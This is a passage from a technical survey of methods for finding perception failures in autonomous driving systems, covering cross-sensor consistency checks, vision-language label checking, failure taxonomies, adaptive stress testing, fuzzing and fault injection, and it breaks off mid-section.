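Counting obstacles is a crude check. If the camera detector misses a van and reports a phantom van elsewhere, the camera and lidar lists have the same length and the misdetection test passes. The misposition test will probably then match the real van with the phantom and fail because they are far apart, so the system still raises an alarm but misidentifies the type of error.

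### When the tests can identify the faulty module

A failed test shows that one of two lists is wrong, but not which one. Antonante and colleagues therefore distinguish fault detection, which establishes that something is wrong, from fault identification, which establishes what. (They use "fault" in the loose sense, which includes a network's misses.) One of their methods looks for the smallest set of failures that would explain all the test results. Here is how it works for three detectors, when there is one van on the road:

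| Detectors that miss the van | Camera–lidar test | Camera–radar test | Lidar–radar test | Smallest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Fail | Fail | Pass | Camera is wrong |
| Lidar | Fail | Pass | Fail | Lidar is wrong |
| Camera and lidar | Pass | Fail | Fail | Radar is wrong |

The last row shows a misdiagnosis. The camera and lidar detectors both wrongly report an empty road, so the simplest explanation is that the radar detector has made a false detection, even though it is the only one working correctly.

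The group worked out when this cannot happen by using a result from the 1960s and 1970s on finding faulty processors in a computer. A system is κ-diagnosable if its tests always identify the failures correctly when at most κ are present at once. If each test compares two outputs and may pass when both are wrong, κ can be at most (N − 1)/2, where N is the number of things that can fail. With two detectors, κ is zero, so the tests cannot reliably identify which one is wrong. With three, κ can be one. Identifying two simultaneous failures takes at least five detectors, which is more than most cars have for the same patch of road.

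The Apollo set-up has 16 possible failures, three for each list and one for each module. Its diagnosability depends on how reliable the tests are:

| Behaviour of the tests | Failures that the tests can always identify |
|---|---|
| Fail whenever either output is wrong | Up to 5 |
| May pass if both outputs are wrong | Up to 3 |
| May pass if any output is wrong | None |

The guarantee covers up to three failures, which in effect means one faulty detector at a time. A module counts as failing whenever its list is wrong, so two wrong detectors make four failures. The tests in the last row are the easiest to build, but they have no guarantee.

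Failures can still be identified without a guarantee. The most accurate method overall was a factor graph, a probabilistic model that learns how often each test misses a failure or raises a false alarm and then infers the most likely combination of failures. It correctly classified 93.3% of the possible failures as present or absent, including 96.7% for the lists and 83.0% for the modules. These percentages overstate how well it identifies failures because they also count every failure correctly marked absent. It identified only about two thirds of the failures that did occur.

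A much simpler method did nearly as well. The group ranked the modules from most to least reliable (radar, fusion, lidar, camera) and, whenever a test failed, marked the lower-ranked module as faulty. This was right 92.4% of the time overall and 85.6% of the time for modules, slightly better than the factor graph did for modules. However, the ranking worked in ten scripted simulator scenarios and would presumably need to change for a foggy road or a weak lidar.

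For a log search, it is often enough to detect that something is wrong and let a person find out what. Raising an alarm whenever any test failed worked best for detection and was correct for 89.1% of samples. The factor graph was correct for only 76.7%, because it sometimes classifies a failed test as a false alarm.

Antonante and colleagues also tried a new scenario, in which a deer crosses the road. The radar detector found the deer and the camera detector did not, so a test failed 7.19 seconds before the collision. At 8.43 metres per second, the car needed 1.4 seconds to stop. In ten more runs, with varied weather and times of day, the alarm came an average of 7.54 seconds before the collision, with no false alarms.

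But as the car approached, the deer left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's. Neither the lidar detector nor the camera detector found it, and for a few metres every test passed even though the deer was in the road directly ahead. The group suggests a fix similar to the rule about vanishing objects. An obstacle that has just left one sensor's view is unlikely to have disappeared, so the software should continue to treat it as present.

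### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model can assess an image even when the detectors agree, but running one on every object in a large archive would take a lot of compute. *AutoVDC* (Vasa, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2025) reduces the compute needed by first using a detector to select suspicious cases.

Their system checks human labels, not a detector's output. It compares the labelled boxes with the detector's own. If no box of the same class overlaps with an IoU of at least 0.65, the case goes to the vision-language model. The model receives a crop of the image with the box drawn on it, and a prompt to check whether the box contains, say, a car and fits well enough.

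To measure how well this works, the group corrupted about 30% of the labels in a set of KITTI images. The table shows what share of the corrupted labels each model recognized, among those that reached it:

| Model | Wrong class | Misplaced box | Missing label | Label with no object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 95% | 59% | 80% | 100% |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 96% | 65% | 74% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 57% | 1% | 99% | 80% |
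| Llama 3.2 Vision | 38% | 14% | 89% | 52% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, fine-tuned | 97% | 90% | 95% | 100% |

The two strongest general-purpose models almost always detected when a car was mislabeled as a pedestrian, but they missed more than a third of the misplaced boxes. DeepSeek-VL2 missed nearly all of them. All these models date from early 2025 or before, and Vasa and colleagues expect that newer ones may need less help with positions.

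The group largely closed the gap by fine-tuning Llama on correct and corrupted labels with written explanations. But the training and test errors were the same artificial kinds, so the 90% may not hold for the mistakes that human labellers make.

The evidence on real mistakes is limited but promising. On KITTI test labels that nobody had corrupted, the system flagged 71 labels, and 39 of them were wrong. Most of the 39 were boxes around objects completely hidden from the camera. The other 32 were false alarms, so a person still needs to check the results.

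The first stage need not be very good. On nuImages, a larger dataset, the group deliberately trained the detector on corrupted labels. Only 19% of the cases it selected were real label errors. Checking them with the fine-tuned model raised this to 78%, and the whole system found 77% of the errors.

A developer could ask a vision-language model the same question about a detector's boxes, or about boxes that a tracker predicts where the detector reported nothing. The model would replace the random forest in Ramanagopal and colleagues' system, with the advantage of having the image as input. It would probably be better at confirming that a missed object is a car than at judging whether a car's box is half a metre too far left.

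The selection stage limits what the model can catch. Suppose a labeller misplaces a van's box by as much as the detector did in the earlier IoU example. Even if the detector's box is perfect, the IoU of 0.67 counts as a match, so the case never reaches the model. Repeated labelling mistakes are missed too, because a detector trained on thousands of vans labelled as cars will also classify them as cars, so there is no conflict to flag.

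### Shared blind spots

Comparing two systems reveals an error only when their outputs disagree, so it misses cases where both make the same mistake. These cases are more common than they would be if the systems' errors were independent.

In the nuScenes results from Cao and colleagues, 31.2% of objects were missed by both the camera and lidar detectors. If the two detectors' misses were independent, the figure would be about 21% (53.6% × 39.8%). Objects that are distant, small or half hidden are difficult for both.

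Shared training data adds to the problem. Antonante and colleagues give the example of two classifiers that learned from similar data and assign the same wrong label, so comparing them cannot reveal the error. If the training images contain no overturned trucks, a second network trained on them may well miss one too. Adding more networks of the same kind can make the agreement look more convincing, but it doesn't make the shared answer more likely to be right.

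Sensors that work on different physical principles help, as the radar did with the deer. A vision-language model can also help because it was trained on a much broader set of images than a driving detector. Neither is fully independent, since a pedestrian behind a parked van is hidden from the camera, the lidar and the vision-language model.

To find out how much a method misses, people have to label some frames that it did not flag. If they label 1,000 random frames and find missed objects in 50, and the method had flagged 20 of those 50, it catches roughly 40% of such frames. But small samples give only loose limits. If people check 1,000 unflagged frames and find no missed objects, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, with 95% confidence. In comma.ai's 750 million training frames, that rate would mean more than two million frames with a missed object.

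### Sorting failures into types

A list of 10,000 flagged frames doesn't tell a developer what to fix. If 2,000 of them show vehicles partly hidden by roadside signs, the developer knows which images to collect. Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, produce such groups automatically, without a list of types to start from. Their method has four steps:

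1. It takes the frames before and after a known failure and drops those that add little. Starting at the failure, it works outward in both directions and keeps a frame only if it differs enough from the last one kept. A network called CLIP, which turns images into lists of numbers, supplies the measure of similarity.
2. A vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, describes the scene in the remaining frames and gives a likely cause in words.
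3. A language model, o4-mini, sorts all the explanations into named types with short descriptions. It does this several times with differently worded prompts and then merges the results.
4. The language model assigns each failure to the types that fit it best and sets aside those that fit none.

Grouping explanations instead of images sorts failures by cause rather than appearance. Two failures at dusk may look alike but have different causes. A car hidden by a sign in sunshine and one hidden by a hedge in rain are missed for the same reason, even though the images look different.

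Gupta and colleagues first tested the method on RoboFail, a set of recordings of robots failing at kitchen tasks, for which experts had already defined eight types of failure. The method's explanations matched the experts' in 76% of the simulated recordings and 57% of the real-robot recordings. The final list covered all eight expert types, while a single pass without merging covered 90% on average. The method then assigned individual failures to types with an F1 score of 85.5%, compared with 32.4% for an alternative that matched explanations to types by the similarity of their wording.

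These results are good, but o4-mini both created the types and scored how well they matched the experts' list, so the scores may be too high.

The test on driving used 1,500 dashcam videos of collisions and near misses. The types included rear-end collisions, right-of-way violations at intersections, unsafe lane changes and failures due to poor visibility. They closely resemble the US Department of Transportation's research-based classification of crashes, which suggests that the groups are sensible. But the videos were of human drivers, because no public collection of failure logs from self-driving cars was available. The poor-visibility type describes what human drivers failed to notice, and a detector may fail in quite different conditions.

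Applying the method to perception errors would require two changes. First, one of the flagging methods above would have to supply the time of each failure, which is obvious for a crash but not for a missed car that the vehicle passed safely. Second, the vision-language model would need the detector's boxes as well as the video, because the video alone doesn't show what the detector missed. In the kitchen tests, the model received the robot's plan of action, which helped it separate planning errors from execution errors.

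Some evidence suggests that the types are useful. Gupta and colleagues gave a vision-language model recent dashcam frames and asked it to predict safety violations. Adding the list of failure types to the prompt raised its F1 score from 54.1% to 71.4%, and from 69.6% to 77.9% on videos from a different dataset. The average warning time increased from 0.47 to 0.61 seconds, which is still very short.

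A test on an indoor robot shows the benefit for training more directly. The robot initially collided in 46% of its runs. After the group added 40,000 training samples from places that matched its failure types, such as places with blank walls and thin objects, the collision rate fell to 18%. Adding the same number of samples from random places reduced it only to 34%.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that some of the explanations will be plausible but wrong. If a quarter of them are wrong, a type can look common just because the model often produces that explanation. A developer should have someone watch a sample of the recordings in each type before spending money on new data.

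### Comparing failures with successes

A taxonomy built only from failures shows which types are common, but not which conditions are dangerous. A rare condition can account for few failures and still be where the detector performs worst. Slice discovery looks for such conditions. A slice is a subset of the data with something in common, such as "cars at night", and the aim is to find slices with an unusually high error rate. These invented numbers show the difference:

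| Condition | Cars present | Flagged misses | Share of all misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary daylight | 90,000 | 630 | 63% | 0.7% |
| Night, with street lights | 8,000 | 220 | 22% | 2.8% |
| Low sun ahead | 2,000 | 150 | 15% | 7.5% |

Most misses happen in daylight because most driving does. But the system is about 11 times as likely to miss a car when the sun is low, and looking only at the failures would not reveal this.

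If the recordings include the time, weather and location, software can calculate these rates directly. Slice discovery can also find conditions that nobody thought to record. A network such as CLIP assigns similar numbers to similar images, and an algorithm uses those numbers to search for groups of similar images where errors are concentrated. A person or a language model then looks at the images in each group and describes what they share. This description may miss the cause of the errors, for example by naming white vans when the detector missed them because of the snow behind them.

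Searching through many slices also produces false leads. If an algorithm tests 1,000 slices at the usual 5% significance level, about 50 will look unusually bad by chance. The developer should check each finding on recordings that the search did not use.

Slice discovery normally uses labels to determine which outputs are wrong. With unlabelled recordings, it has to use the flagged cases instead, so errors that the flagging method misses will also be missing from the slices. For example, if a detector never reports distant cars in heavy fog, few of those frames are flagged, and heavy fog could appear to be one of the detector's safest conditions.

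## Searching for conditions under which perception fails

Recorded drives contain only the conditions a fleet has already encountered. If no car has passed a cyclist in heavy rain, testers can't tell from the logs whether the detector would detect one. They can instead create such conditions, by altering recorded sensor data or building scenes in a simulator, and let an algorithm search for the ones that cause failures. This gives them ground truth for every frame, but the same failures might not happen on a real road.

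Most random trials test harmless conditions, so these algorithms use the result of each trial to choose the next. Similar searches can choose sensor faults, as the tool FADE does, or faults inside the car's computer.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing (AST) looks for the most likely way a system can fail. Engineers first used it on software that prevents aircraft collisions. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) sets out the general method.

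A test consists of short time steps. In each step, the search algorithm adds a disturbance, such as noise in a measured position, and the driving system responds. The simulator then returns the probability of that disturbance and whether the system has failed. The test ends at the first failure or when time runs out.

This is a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions in which an agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. In AST the agent is the search algorithm, whereas in robotics it is usually the robot. The algorithm's actions are the disturbances, and it earns the most reward when the car fails. The goal is to find the most probable sequence of disturbances a₁, a₂, …, a_T that ends in a failure. If the disturbances are independent, the probability of a sequence is p(a₁) × p(a₂) × … × p(a_T).

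The reward R for each step has three cases:

- R = 0 if the system has failed;
- R = log p(a) if it has not failed and time remains;
- R = −α if time has run out without a failure, where α is a large number such as 10,000.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the total reward for a sequence that causes a failure is the logarithm of its probability. The penalty α ensures that even a very unlikely failure scores better than no failure.

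A simple disturbance from Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022), in *How Do We Fail?*, shows how this works. Each lidar point on a car disappears with probability θ = 0.1, independently of the others. If the car has m points and n of them disappear, the probability of that exact pattern is

p(a) = θⁿ (1 − θ)ᵐ⁻ⁿ

Suppose a car has 20 lidar points in each of three frames, and the tracker loses it if 5 points disappear in every frame or 12 disappear in the last one. These numbers are invented. With natural logarithms and α = 10,000, the rewards are:

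| Sequence | Points removed per frame | Log-likelihood per frame | Failure? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | 5, 5, 5 | −13.1, −13.1, −13.1 | Yes | −39.3 |
| Concentrated | 0, 0, 12 | −2.1, −2.1, −28.5 | Yes | −32.7 |
| Undisturbed | 0, 0, 0 | −2.1, −2.1, −2.1 | No | −10,006.3 |

Each removed point makes a pattern nine times less likely (0.9 / 0.1). The concentrated sequence removes three fewer points than the spread-out one, so it is 9³ = 729 times as likely, and the search will return it.

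"Most likely" here refers to the single most probable pattern of disturbances that causes a failure. A car with 20 points loses two per frame on average, but the most likely single pattern is to lose none. In this example, the search therefore returns the smallest disturbance that causes a failure rather than a typical one. Koren and his co-authors note that the result gives an upper limit on the probability of any other individual failure, but many less likely failures can still add up to a larger risk. The limit holds only if the search has found the true optimum, and they warn that it can get stuck on a local one.

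### Tree search and deep reinforcement learning

Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree in which each branch is a sequence of disturbances. It picks a promising branch, extends it, runs the simulation to the end and uses the total reward to update its estimates for the steps along that branch. An additional rule limits how fast the tree can branch, because there may be infinitely many possible disturbances.

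In AST, the tree search chooses seeds for the simulator's random number generator rather than the disturbances themselves. The same seeds always reproduce the same run, so the algorithm can return to any earlier point without access to the internal state of the system under test.

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to produce the disturbances. The network outputs a probability distribution over disturbances, the algorithm samples from it, and training makes the disturbances that led to high rewards more likely.

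Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, compared the two methods on a simulated car approaching a crosswalk. The search controlled how the pedestrians accelerated and how much noise the car's measurements of them contained. Rewards closer to zero indicate more likely collisions:

| Pedestrians | Simulator steps, tree search | Simulator steps, deep learning | Reward, tree search | Reward, deep learning |
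|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, near the road | 491 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −62 |
| One, farther back | 1.85 million | 0.8 million | −38 | −1.7 |
| Two | 1.61 billion | 1 million | −161 | −52 |

Deep learning found more likely collisions than tree search in every case. Koren and colleagues write that it needed less than 1% of the simulator steps that tree search used, but it needed 43% when the pedestrian was farther back. Their step counts for tree search also cover 100 runs, to allow for its variability. Tree search left a little sensor noise in every step, which lowered its reward, but it would still have scored worse than deep learning without this noise.

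The neural network received the simulator's state as input. Tree search doesn't need that state, which is an advantage when the system under test is a chain of perception modules with a large internal state. Delecki and colleagues used tree search.

### Simulated rain on real lidar scans

Earlier work used adaptive stress testing (AST) to search for crashes. Delecki and colleagues adapted it to search for wrong perception estimates and called the result Perception AST (PAST). The search changes only the lidar data and leaves the traffic exactly as the test car recorded it.

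They tested three modules that researchers often use as baselines on nuScenes. PointPillars detects objects in the lidar scan, AB3DMOT tracks them, and CoverNet predicts their paths by choosing from a fixed set of candidates.

The rain is simulated with LISA, a program that models how raindrops scatter laser light. For a given rain rate, it removes some points, adds noise to the measured distances and creates false points where beams reflect off drops. The group modified LISA to accept a random seed and calculate the log-likelihood of each disturbance, as AST requires.

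A tracking failure occurs when a vehicle's estimated position is more than 2 metres off or the tracker loses the vehicle. A prediction failure occurs when all five of CoverNet's most confident paths end more than 15 metres from the vehicle's actual end point. Failures that also happen without rain do not count. The group notes that manufacturers and policymakers should set such thresholds in practice. Under a fixed limit of 2 metres, an error on a distant car counts the same as one on a car in the next lane.

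In a preliminary test, the search could remove points from only one car, which was turning left. It left the first frames unchanged and then removed 15 points from the front of the car. The detector's estimate of the car's heading flipped by almost 180 degrees, and CoverNet predicted that the car would drive off in the opposite direction. An existing attack method, Iterative Salience Occlusion (ISO), removed 112 points over the whole sequence. The detector then never found the car, so CoverNet made no prediction for it.

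The main test used 123 nuScenes scenes, each 20 seconds long and recorded in clear weather. Random search used the same rain model and the same number of iterations, up to 2,000 per scene.

| Failures counted | Rain rate | Scenes with a failure, random search | Scenes with a failure, PAST | Observations up to the failure, random search | Observations up to the failure, PAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
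| Tracking and prediction | 20–40 mm/h | 25.1% | 51.2% | 12.2 | 7.5 |
| Tracking and prediction | 5–15 mm/h | 22.1% | 31.7% | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| Prediction only | 5–15 mm/h | 21.9% | 29.3% | 16.5 | 9.5 |

PAST found failures in more scenes than random search did, and those failures took fewer observations to develop. The method is meant to find likely failures, and the prediction failures it found were more likely than those from random search.

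The advantage is smaller when measured by computing time, because PAST took 90 minutes per scene on average and random search took 60. Per hour, PAST found failures in about a third more scenes than random search in heavy rain, and in slightly fewer scenes in the other two tests. Random search would probably find failures more slowly if it ran for longer, because it would already have found the easy ones.

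ISO caused failures in 69.1% of scenes, more than PAST, but it removed 8.1% of the points on the affected vehicle. Delecki and colleagues report that PAST removed 0.04% in heavy rain, or one point in 2,500. Most cars have far fewer than 2,500 points in a single scan. If the figure is correct, most of the PAST failures must have come from noisy distances and false points. Real rain also produces both, so they are much more realistic than ISO's targeted deletions.

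In one scene, the ego vehicle is waiting at a traffic light, and the car just to its left starts to drive straight ahead. In dry conditions, the system predicts this correctly. With the simulated rain that PAST selected, the detected boxes rotate to the right, and CoverNet predicts that the car will cut in front of the ego vehicle. A driving agent acting on this prediction might brake hard unnecessarily and risk a rear-end collision. The experiment did not include a planner, so it doesn't show whether the ego vehicle would have braked.

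### Unavoidable and repeated failures

AST rewards any likely failure, including those that no driver could have prevented. In two of the three crosswalk scenarios, the pedestrian turned toward the car and caused the collision. A developer can't learn what to fix from such a result. The scenario with the pedestrian farther back was more useful, because it showed that the car ignored people until they had stepped into the road.

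AST also tends to find the same failure repeatedly, because small variations on a likely failure also score well and the reward does not favor different failures. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, changed the reward to address both problems.

To exclude unavoidable collisions, they used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules that define safe distances and how a car must respond when a gap is too small. With their settings, a car travelling at 11.1 metres per second toward a stationary obstacle needs a gap of 11.1² / (2 × 0.7 × 9.8), or about 9 metres. If the car is closer than that and also too close sideways, it must follow the rules for braking or moving apart. A collision counts as a failure only if the car broke the rules in more than a chosen share of the time steps.

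The group tested this on the crosswalk with one pedestrian. Under the original reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. Under the new reward, the car broke the rules at some point in every run that ended in a collision, and in most of those runs it did so for more than a quarter of the run. In one example found with the new reward, sensor noise caused the car to drive on when a pedestrian walked out in front of it. In an example found with the original reward, the pedestrian walked into the side of a passing car.

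For repeated failures, the group added a bonus based on the average distance between the paths in a new failure and those in earlier ones. They tested it with two cars and two pedestrians, and asked for 25 failures:

| Type of failure | Original reward | With bonus |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian moves too close to a car | 25 | 15 |
| The first car brakes too little for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| The second car follows the first too closely | 0 | 6 |

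With the bonus, the search found two kinds of failure that the original search had missed, although the pedestrian still caused 15 of the 25 failures. Corso and colleagues tested the two changes separately and left combining them for later work. The bonus also rewards different paths, even though failures on those paths may have the same cause. The car followed simple driving rules using noisy positions, so the tests did not include a detector.

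In PAST, blame is less of a problem because a tracking error is the perception system's error, whoever would be at fault in a crash. But if rain hides a car almost completely, no software could track it. Repetition clearly did affect PAST. When tracking and prediction failures both counted, it found only tracking failures, because the tracker failed before a prediction could go wrong. Delecki and colleagues had to stop counting tracking failures to find any prediction failures.

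### Fuzzing Apollo's perception

Fuzzing tests a program by running it on many altered inputs and altering the promising ones further. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Pham, Yang and Yang, 2024) presents SimsV, a fuzzer that tests Apollo 7.0 in the LGSVL simulator.

SimsV starts with ten scenes, each containing one random obstacle. It takes a scene from a queue and randomly adds, removes, moves, swaps or rotates obstacles, or changes an obstacle's speed. Apollo then drives through the new scene for five seconds. SimsV scores the scene by either the average number of obstacles Apollo missed or the number of newly activated neurons in Apollo's detection networks. If the new scene scores better than the old one, SimsV keeps it for further changes. Otherwise, SimsV returns the old scene to the queue.

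SimsV uses the simulator's own list of obstacles as the test oracle. It matches this list with Apollo's in every frame, keeping pedestrians and vehicles separate so that a detected car is not matched to a pedestrian Apollo missed.

In 300 neuron-guided runs with both camera and lidar, the median recall was 0.6, so in half the runs Apollo missed at least 40% of the obstacles on average, even though the scenes contained only one to three. Pedestrians were the main problem, with a median detection rate of 30% of frames, compared with 80% for cars. In many runs, Apollo never detected any of the pedestrians.

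Pham and colleagues then continued selected runs for up to 45 seconds to see whether the misses had consequences. From 1,200 runs in total, they describe eight collisions, one unnecessary stop and four cases in which the car ended up in the wrong place. (They give the total as 11, though these counts add up to 13.) In one collision, Apollo never detected a deer crossing the road. In another, it detected a pedestrian in only 45% of frames over four seconds and planned its path without accounting for them. Detection became reliable half a second before impact, which was too late to stop.

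The fuzzer clearly found dangerous scenes, but Pham and colleagues report no comparison with unguided changes, so whether the guidance helped is less clear. The neuron score had little room to improve. Over 300 scenes, the share of activated neurons in the lidar network rose only from 81% to 83%. LGSVL could not simulate radar for Apollo, and a car with radar might have detected some of the missed obstacles.

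### Failures caused by one module

Several of SimsV's collisions had more than one cause. In some, Apollo missed the pedestrian and also planned a path with too little clearance. A developer who wants to improve the detector needs cases where the detector alone was responsible.

Collision searches rarely isolate perception failures. In a preliminary study reported in *MoDitector* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), the existing tool BehAVExplor found 265 collisions, only six of which involved errors in perception alone. Testing the detector separately is also not enough, because most of its errors do no harm. When the researchers randomly resized or shifted the detected boxes by up to 10%, only about 3% of runs failed.

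MoDitector searches for collisions in which only the chosen module made an error during the last half second. It tests Pylot, an open-source modular driving agent, in CARLA. To avoid attributing earlier modules' errors to a later one, MoDitector checks whether the planner's path hits the objects that perception and prediction reported.

MoDitector gives each scenario a score that rises with the chosen module's error and falls with the other modules' average error and the car's smallest distance from a collision. It makes small changes to the weather and traffic speeds in high-scoring scenarios, and gives low-scoring ones new routes, speeds and weather.

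The group tested four situations, including merging onto a highway and turning left at an intersection. Each search had three hours, and the table shows the number of perception-only collisions across the four situations, averaged over three repetitions:

| Method | Perception-only collisions |
|---|---|
| Random scenarios | 7.7 |
| AVFuzzer | 13.0 |
| BehAVExplor | 18.3 |
| MoDitector | 55.3 |

The perception oracle can count perfect perception as an error. It multiplies each object's IoU by a weight that falls to zero at the edge of the sensing range, then subtracts the average from 1. A score above 0.5 counts as an error. If the range is 100 metres and the only object is a perfectly detected car 60 metres away, the score is 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.6. Objects this far away matter little just before a collision, but several of them can still raise the score.

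Wang and colleagues also checked their results without relying on this formula. They reran each perception-only collision with CARLA's ground truth in place of the detector's output, and 89.2% of the collisions disappeared, so better perception would have prevented most of them. However, the strict definition excludes collisions that need two errors at once, which were the most common kind in the preliminary study.

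A search guided toward near-collisions can also miss failures, because it may never try the easier cases that some systems fail. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared eight autopilots and found that some had accidents in test cases that were not among the most critical. This happened much more often with end-to-end systems than with modular ones.

### Several agents sharing one search

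*Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Gu, Koufos and colleagues, 2026) presents CREAD, a framework that divides the search among three software agents. The first uses a large language model to write traffic scenarios with conditions such as fog or dusk. A simulator runs each scenario with and without errors in how the car perceives its surroundings. The second agent compares the two runs using metamorphic relations, and reports a violation if the errors make the driving much less safe. The third, an orchestrator, picks scenarios to develop further, favouring those that produced severe or unusual failures. The agents share their results through a common data store.

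Gu and colleagues ran 50 iterations of each version in HighwayEnv, a simple traffic simulator. The table shows failures per 100 scenarios:

| Version | Highway | Roundabout |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario writer only | 12 | 38 |
| Writer and validator, without coordination | 14 | 58 |
| Full CREAD | 52 | 52 |

Coordination helped a great deal on the highway but not on the roundabout, where failures were easy to find without it. However, the collision rate rose in both settings with coordination, from 2.0% to 13.0% on the highway and from 11.5% to 15.7% on the roundabout.

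These early results are about how to organize a search and reveal little about perception. HighwayEnv has no cameras or lidar, so CREAD adds errors directly to the positions and speeds that the car receives, and the car follows fixed rules. The failure types also include "perception fault", a safety-relevant difference between the true and perceived surroundings. The test itself introduces this difference, so collisions and near misses are better evidence than the total number of failures.

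### Do simulated failures happen on real roads?

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) warns that a simulator can report failures that would not happen on a real road, or miss failures that would. It reviews 235 studies on the gap between simulation and reality. Only 61 of them used more than one kind of measure, such as the accuracy of the sensor data and the behaviour of the car. Even those 61 do not necessarily show which differences change the result of a test.

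Perception is especially hard to test in simulation. Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, said that a simulator good enough for testing planning may be unsuitable for testing perception, because lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour are expensive or difficult to reproduce.

The most direct evidence comes from a small model car. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran matching tests with a modular and an end-to-end driving system in four set-ups:

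| Set-up | Sensor data | Car's movement |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Simulated | Simulated |
| Vehicle in the loop | Simulated | Real |
| Mixed reality | Real, with simulated objects added | Real |
| Real world | Real | Real |

Unrealistic sensor data changed the car's behaviour more than unrealistic movement did. Mixed reality was the only artificial set-up that reproduced the real failures. The car drove indoors on tracks a few metres across, so the effect may differ in size on a road, but the comparison separates the effects of sensing from those of movement.

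This result supports adding rain to real scans, as PAST does, rather than building the whole scene in a simulator. The comparison isn't exact, since the mixed-reality tests added objects, while rain can alter points anywhere in the scan. Delecki and colleagues did not check whether the same modules fail in the same way in real rain. Recordings of wet drives would allow only a partial check, because nobody could replay the same traffic without the rain.

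SimsV's results are harder to interpret. Apollo missed many simulated pedestrians, but LGSVL has only 11 pedestrian models, which may differ from real people in appearance or lidar returns. Pham and colleagues confirmed that the sensor data reached Apollo intact but did not test how realistic it was. They acknowledge that real lidar depends on surface materials and weather in ways that simulators may not capture. Weaknesses in Apollo, the simulator or both could therefore explain the misses.

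Tests on full-size vehicles are still limited. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) ran 9,726 simulated scenarios in its first set of experiments, along with a small number of tests on a real vehicle. Perception also got worse in the real tests, as the researchers expected from the simulations. This supports the general trend, but not each individual simulation result.

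*Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting* (2025) describes a more systematic check. Gaussian splatting rebuilds a recorded scene from many small, soft-edged blobs so that software can render it from new positions. The developers ran the same driving software on real roads and in the rebuilt scenes, and measured how far the simulated car drifted from the real one. In the 50 clips they used, the car either followed another car or had one cut in front of it. Agreement in such clips is useful evidence, but it doesn't establish that the simulator would reproduce a rare missed detection.

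A less detailed simulation can sometimes make a more useful test. *SAVME* (Schlichting, Boord and colleagues, 2023) tested a car with a camera and lidar, searching at the same time for dangerous scenarios and for simulator settings that needed less computation. With shadows off and two updates per second instead of ten, the simulator ran in a quarter of the usual time. In 74% of the chosen scenarios, the car failed in both the faster and the detailed simulator. Random scenarios in the detailed simulator produced failures 17% of the time. Together, the better scenarios and the faster runs yielded almost 18 times as many failures per hour. But the results were checked only against the detailed simulator, so any error the two simulators shared would have gone unnoticed.

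For now, a simulated perception failure is best treated as a lead. A developer can look for similar cases in fleet recordings, or stage the scene on a closed track with a dummy pedestrian. Checking only the simulated failures in these ways will expose false alarms, but not dangers that the simulator missed. To find those, testers also need to stage some scenes that the car handled safely in simulation.

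## What is injected, where, and for how long

Fault injection tests how a driving system responds when part of the vehicle goes wrong, for example when a lens cracks or a message arrives late, whereas searches like PAST and SimsV test how it responds to its surroundings. Because testers introduce the fault themselves, they don't have to wait for it to happen in traffic, and in a simulator they can do this without risk of injury.

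### Runs with and without the fault

A fault-injection test has four steps:

1. The tester runs a scenario without any fault and records how the car drives. Engineers call this reference the golden run.
2. The tester writes a fault model, which specifies where the fault occurs (location), what it does to the data (value), what starts it (trigger) and how long it lasts (duration).
3. The scenario runs again with the same traffic, weather and random seeds, and the injection software introduces the fault once the trigger condition occurs.
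4. The tester compares the two runs.

The golden run is essential because driving agents also crash without any injected fault. If the car hits a pedestrian in both runs, the fault did not cause the collision. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2025) criticizes earlier tests of camera failures for not checking whether the same violations would have happened without the failures.

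One run with the fault and one without may not be enough to show that the fault caused a crash. Driving software consists of many programs running in parallel, and small timing differences can change what the car does. If an agent crashes in 2 of 20 runs without the fault and in 5 of 20 runs with it, the difference could easily be chance, so the tester needs more runs of both kinds.

A fault can also stay dormant. If the trigger is "a pedestrian within 20 metres" and no pedestrian comes that close, the run provides no evidence about the fault. A fault is activated when its trigger condition occurs and the fault changes a value. Counting dormant faults as tolerated would make the system look safer than it is.

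### One fault specified in full

Suppose the ego vehicle relies on a camera alone and approaches a van that has stopped in its lane. It is travelling at 15 metres per second. In the golden run it starts to brake when the gap is 45 metres and stops in good time. With these invented numbers, a complete specification of a frozen camera could look like this:

| Field | Specification |
|---|---|
| Location | Images from the front camera, before they reach the detector |
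| Value | A copy of the last image before the fault replaces every new image |
| Trigger | The gap to the van first falls below 60 metres |
| Duration | 2 seconds (20 images at 10 per second) |

During the fault, the image keeps showing the van 60 metres away. Because the ego vehicle is moving, the tracker may even conclude that the van is driving ahead at the same speed, so the agent has no reason to brake. When live images return, the gap is 30 metres. If the agent takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it stops about 4 metres short of the van. Small changes to the trigger or duration give very different results:

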